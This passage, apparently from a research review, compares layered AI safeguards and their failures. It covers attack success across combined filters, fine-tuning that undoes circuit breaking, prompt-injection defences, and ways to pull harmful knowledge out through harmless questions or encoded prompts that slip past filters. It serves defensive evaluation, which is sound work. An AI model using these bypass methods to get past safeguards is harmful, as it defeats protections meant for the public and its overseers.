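One essential control was to run the attack three times with no safeguards. Requests that succeeded in one run tended to succeed in the others, with an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from that, so much of what looked like shared weakness came from some requests being easier to get answered than others.

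They also gave the bare model the same prompts as the safeguards. Four of the seven safeguards let nearly every attack prompt through unchanged. Two of these had a correlation of 1 with each other, but only because neither had blocked anything.

The table compares the complete systems with the estimate a developer would get by counting the requests that beat every layer in separate tests.

| Safeguards in place | Estimated attack success | Best single layer | Measured attack success |
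|---|---|---|---|
| Two probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| All except the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Six layers combined did better than the best single layer, but the improvement was less than half what was estimated. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than its stronger member. With all seven safeguards in place, the guard model provided nearly all the protection, but its effectiveness depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attempts by one automated method and 19% by another that used about a thirtieth as many tries.

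The probe results are a reason to doubt that activations provide an independent check. The better probe caught 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but none of the 300 attack prompts optimised against it. These were simple probes on an old model, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's more elaborate ones.

Combining layers also combines their false alarms, and sometimes adds new ones. The bare model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. When the layers were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of the requests. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had caused the model to refuse. Some layers change the prompt or the model's instructions, and these changes interact.

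Measuring a small overlap takes a lot of attacks. By the formula used earlier for clean records, a tester who wants to show that two layers jointly miss no more than 0.25% of attacks needs about 1,200 attempts without a joint miss:

3/1,200 = 0.25%

The result can also go out of date when a supplier changes a model. During Yang's tests, 50 of 112 batches sent to one judge came back from a different version than the one requested, usually without warning. A tester should record which version produced each verdict and repeat the measurement after a change.

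### When an attacker can beat one layer at a time

Two layers that miss attacks independently still don't protect a system much if the attacker can work on them separately. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past each layer. If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, they must beat both layers at once, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts on average. If they can see which layer stopped each attempt, they can beat the first in about 100 attempts, keep what worked, and beat the second in about 100 more, for a total of about 200.

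If a company closes each suspicious account after 20 attempts, the attacker needs 500 accounts in the first case and 10 in the second.

This calculation assumes that attackers can change the second layer's input without losing their bypass of the first. That is less likely if one classifier evaluates the prompt and answer together, since changing either can alter how it classifies the pair.

In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI and others, staged attacks succeeded 71% of the time against a layered pipeline that had stopped every conventional attack on the same questions. The researchers built the pipeline themselves from models probably smaller than those in commercial products, but they let it wrongly block up to 15% of harmless requests, which few companies could tolerate.

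One recommendation is for companies not to reveal which layer refused a request. The refusal should have the same wording and take the same time whether the input filter, the model or the output filter was responsible. This is hard to do if a service shows an answer as the model writes it, because a user who sees it stop halfway knows that the prompt got past the input filter. Hiding this would mean holding back the whole answer until the checks finish, which makes the service slower for everyone.

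McKenzie and colleagues also recommend keeping the models used as filters separate from any the public can obtain, because an attacker could practise on a public copy without the company noticing. They advise testing the complete system with attacks designed to beat several layers. A company that tests only with attacks meant for a single layer may wrongly conclude that its system is robust when those attacks fail.

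### Filtering together with circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most informative test of layered safeguards for open-weight models, combining data filtering with circuit breaking. To test whether a filtered model can use knowledge supplied in the prompt, they took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the material the filter was meant to remove and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, hard for a non-expert without it, and answerable by an expert either way.

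Each model took the test twice, once with the abstracts and once without. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract, as did the unfiltered model. Models that also had circuit breaking did poorly even when the abstract contained the answer, because circuit breaking acts on the topic wherever the information comes from. The drawback is that a biologist who pastes in a paper would presumably get no help with it either.

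The combination also did better than filtering alone against prompts containing sample questions and answers, and against latent-space attacks. It may have helped slightly against fine-tuning too.

No combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the relevant text, probably because each layer covered a weakness that the other left open. Fine-tuning quickly disables circuit breaking, even with harmless text, and the supplied passage then provides the information that the filter removed. The attacker has to carry out two steps, but the second takes almost no effort once they have the passage.

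O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker limited extra help, because the attacker could use the same tool without the model. Their test is weak evidence about papers a novice couldn't follow, because its questions were meant to be easy for anyone with the abstract.

Filtering can also be combined with safeguards other than circuit breaking, such as suppression during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi found that adding suppression more than doubled resistance to fine-tuning at every model size they tested.

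Layering is more promising on a closed service, where customers normally can't remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning. An attacker who gets past a classifier there still faces a model that never learned the material, and the company can monitor any text the attacker pastes in. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could also use a filtered model's ability to work from supplied text, by connecting the model to a restricted library when a trusted user needs the material.

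## Testing which design features explain durability

The safeguards that lasted differ from the ones that broke in several ways. For example, a model trained on filtered data lacks knowledge that RMU only suppresses, but filtering is also newer, and fewer outsiders have attacked it. To learn which difference matters, we need comparisons that change only one feature, and three published experiments come close to doing this.

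### Knowledge that is absent or only hidden

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models and circuit-broken models in the same way. The models shared a design and had trained on the same amount of text, so the comparison is fairly clean. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia restored the circuit-broken models' biology scores but not the filtered models', which suggests that only the circuit-broken models still had the knowledge.

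One objection is that circuit breaking is only one way to hide knowledge, and that a team proposing filtering has little reason to make the alternative strong. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because it was the hardest method to undo by tampering in an earlier comparison, and they left out TAR because it was resource-intensive and delicate. The Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues is a better answer to the objection. Two models behaved almost identically, but the one previously trained on Korean relearned it much faster than the one that had never been trained on it.

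The absence of dangerous knowledge only partly explains why filtered models are durable, because Rosati and colleagues made a filtered model learn the missing biology faster by rewriting its weights without changing its outputs. Filtering also helps against only some attacks. Filtered models did better than circuit-broken ones against algorithmically optimised prompts, but worse when the prompt contained sample questions and answers.

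### Prompt and answer judged together or apart

Cunningham and colleagues changed little else when they moved to a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. They set both systems to block 0.1% of the same public conversations and reused the old prompt classifier without retraining it.

However, the old answer classifier was a smaller model than its replacement. Testers may have found fewer serious jailbreaks afterwards because the new classifier was larger, not because it could also see the prompt. Giving the small classifier the prompt would have separated the two explanations.

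The counts are also too small to settle much, with 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries before the change and 2 in 226,000 after it. If both systems had the same true rate, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 226/921 chance of turning up in the new one, and the chance of two or fewer turning up there would have been about 25%. Adding the later systems gives stronger statistics, but those systems also differ in other ways.

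### Actions limited by rules or by a detector

The closest comparison for planted text is AutoDojo, where Progent's written rules withstood adaptive attacks, while adaptive attacks on the same model got past PIGuard, a trained detector, 28% of the time. Detectors also did badly against human attackers, who produced 123 successful injections against them in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, even under the strictest setting.

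Rules about which actions are allowed probably held up better than detectors because an attacker can reword planted text until a detector's verdict changes, but rewording doesn't change which actions a rule allows. Still, one set of rules is weak evidence, and Progent had no measurable effect when other researchers adapted it to a command shell. A fair comparison would also hold usefulness constant, since rules can stop attacks by blocking legitimate work.

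### Six features, with cases for and against

| Feature | A case for it | A case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability absent | Fine-tuning on Wikipedia undid circuit breaking but not filtering | Filtered models answered biology questions when the prompt supplied the facts |
| Decision made outside the attacked model | On the same bounty queries, 14% got harmful answers with refusal training and 0.5% with two separate classifiers | Adaptive attacks got past three of four separate detectors over 90% of the time |
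| Little feedback to the attacker | Testers who could see the classifiers' labels broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round | Competition participants beat every defence they faced, even with limited feedback |
| Narrow domain | Anthropic's 2025 guard refused far less traffic when it covered only chemical weapons | RMU also had narrow targets, and ten unrelated examples undid most of its effect on biology |
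| Repair possible | OpenAI's repair cut a known jailbreak's success on hacking tasks from 10% to zero | Testers found new jailbreaks after every round of repairs |
| Guarantee stated | None of 629 attacks beat CaMeL in an outside test | Planted false data misled CaMeL in 23% of attacks under its normal policies |

Moving the decision outside the model does not seem to be enough to make a safeguard durable. CaMeL's interpreter and a trained detector both run outside the model, but only the detector has to interpret text that the attacker wrote, so it is more useful to ask whether the attacker's wording can change the decision.

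Limited feedback mostly slows attacks, and quick repair mostly shortens how long they work. A narrow domain helps a classifier indirectly, because the developer can set a strict threshold without blocking many customers, but it does not help a method that leaves the knowledge in the model's weights.

### Other explanations for survival

Design may have little to do with durability. The safeguards that held up may be newer, attacked less often, tested by their own developers, judged by a more lenient standard, or meant to prevent a narrower range of harms.

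A safeguard's age and the attention it has received from attackers can explain much of the difference in results between experiments, but not differences within one experiment, where the same people attacked both versions. For example, nobody outside the original teams appears to have attacked selective gradient masking or distillation, so the lack of reported breaks is very weak evidence that they are durable.

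Results were worse when outsiders rather than the makers ran the attacks, both for filtered models and for Anthropic's two-stage cascade. This is a reason to discount makers' own figures, but not all equally. Under outside attack, the filtered model kept part of its advantage, while RMU lost nearly all of its effect.

The definition of a successful attack matters most for classifiers. The prototype in Anthropic's first bounty held because an attack counted as successful only if a single strategy worked on every question. Nasr and colleagues counted each harmful request separately, and the prototype failed by that standard.

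A safeguard may hold up because it covers fewer harms, which is partly an alternative to explanations based on design and partly a design choice itself. Filtering worked on biology but gave little protection against toxic behaviour, so its success there is no reason to expect it to work on every harm.

### What happened with image classifiers

Something similar happened with image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers usually find these changes by following gradients. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined a group of recent defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Most relied on misleading gradients, which stopped standard attacks from finding the harmful changes. The changes still existed, and attackers who worked around the gradients could use them to fool the classifier. TAR later failed in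 a comparable way, because it disrupted the start of fine-tuning without removing the knowledge from the model.

Adversarial training did much better and largely kept its claimed robustness. An algorithm searches for the worst small change δ to each training image x, and the classifier learns from the altered image. Training minimises

average over images of [ max L(θ, x + δ) for all δ no larger than ε ]

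where θ stands for the classifier's weights and L for its error. The claim covers only changes up to the size ε, so an attacker who alters the image more, or in a different way, is outside it.

Language-model developers can copy the constant search for new attacks, but they will find it harder to make a similarly narrow claim. An image-classifier developer can state how much each pixel may change, but there is no comparable measure of how far a disguised request is from an honest one. The precedent for detectors is also discouraging. Nasr and colleagues cite 2017 work in which attackers fooled an image classifier and its detector at the same time.

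### Harmful knowledge from harmless answers

Some limits on filtering don't depend on how well a developer trains the filter. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that judges each answer separately. Suppose a reader asks the detective-novel chatbot, in different conversations, which guests were left-handed, who arrived after ten and who had a key to the library. No answer names the murderer, but a reader who knows how the clues fit together can work it out. In general, an attacker assembles a forbidden text w from permitted pieces e:

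w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where S is the way the pieces combine. A filter that sees one piece at a time can't block w without also blocking harmless answers.

This assumes that the attacker knows S, can work out which pieces to request, and can request them in conversations that the filter doesn't connect. A novice may not know enough to do this. The pieces must also contain something new to the attacker. For example, a model that will print single letters doesn't help someone who doesn't already know what to spell. The argument doesn't show that access controls or monitoring a user across conversations would fail, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend both. It also doesn't apply to a model that never learned the pieces.

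A stricter proven result applies to filters that see only the answer. If a model can encode its answers in any way a user asks, and the filter doesn't know the code, any permitted text could encode a forbidden one. The filter must then allow everything or nothing. This proof does not cover a filter that also reads the prompt, where the instructions for the code may appear. This is a better reason than the bounty counts to judge the prompt and answer together.

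Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much leaks through harmless-looking questions. A small attacker model questioned a larger, guarded model, then used the replies to answer WMDP questions that the guard classed as unsafe. They scored each attack by the attacker's probability p of the right answer before and after:

leakage = p(after) × ln(p(after) / p(before))

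A rise from 25% to 80%, for example, gives 0.8 × ln 3.2 ≈ 0.93. On biology, the average was 0.95 with one attacker model and 0.59 with another, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for an automated jailbreak. Attacks averaged about six exchanges, and the guard flagged fewer than one per attack on average. The guard was a small open-weight classifier, and a commercial one might have caught more.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that guarantees a limit ε on the expected leakage from each answer. It returns the model's real answer with probability

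t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one answer)

or always, if that leakage is already below ε. Otherwise the user gets nothing useful. If one answer could leak 0.9 and the developer allows 0.09, users get a real answer one time in ten. To keep the total for ten questions at 0.09, the developer could return only one answer in a hundred, even if the answers leak independently. Honest users lose the same share of answers wherever the developer applies the mechanism. The largest leakage would also be very hard to calculate for a real model, so the mechanism is more useful for showing the price of a guarantee than as a product.

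### Prompts that a weaker filter can't detect

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that read prompts. They use a time-lock puzzle, which its creator can make quickly but which takes anyone else a set amount of computation to open. One such puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

This means starting with r and squaring t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. With r = 2, t = 5 and n = 33, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. These five squarings raise 2 to the power 32. The creator knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 32 with 12, its remainder after dividing by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Dividing 2¹² by 33 also leaves a remainder of 4. With enormous primes and a very large t, this shortcut saves a huge amount of work, and cryptographers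 believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one by one.

In the proof, an attacker encodes a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals, and that ordinary prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle. It also requires a model specially built to find these puzzles and act on them. The theorem shows that prompt filters can't protect every possible model, but it doesn't show that any current product is impossible to protect. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but reply that security flaws have seemed contrived before, including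 one that attackers used in 2016 to steal over $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

They prove a similar result for filters on answers, including filters that run longer than the model. This result applies only when the harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. A specialist can usually recognise instructions for a weapon, so the result is less worrying for filters that block weapons advice.

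Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. Their proof supports this as a claim about guarantees for all models. A developer can still use a filter to make attacks on a particular model harder, or use a probe that reads the model's activations, since the proof assumes a filter without that access. Data filtering and rules on tool calls don't depend on recognising harmful prompts.

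### Choosing a safeguard for a deployment

| Deployment | Main attacker | Features to look for | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a closed service | Sends prompts | Prompt and answer judged together, little feedback, quick repair | Classifier guard with account monitoring |
| Model that anyone can download | Has the weights | Capability absent | Pretraining data filtering |
| Assistant that reads outside text and can send messages or pay | Plants text | Decisions that the attacker's wording can't change, guarantee stated | Plans made before reading outside text, and rules on tool calls |

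A closed service that expects specialists with automated tools should combine the first two rows. Such attackers have beaten strong classifiers, and filtering leaves less for them to extract when they do. The company should also monitor accounts across conversations to catch anyone collecting harmless pieces. An assistant open to the public needs both the first and third rows, because its own users may be attackers.

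A developer who publishes weights can't rely on detectors, account limits, tool rules or repairs, so they should estimate what it would cost to teach the model the material filtered out of its training data. They should also assume that an attacker can put documents in the prompt. If the model would be dangerous in the hands of someone willing to pay that much, filtering is not enough to justify publishing its weights.
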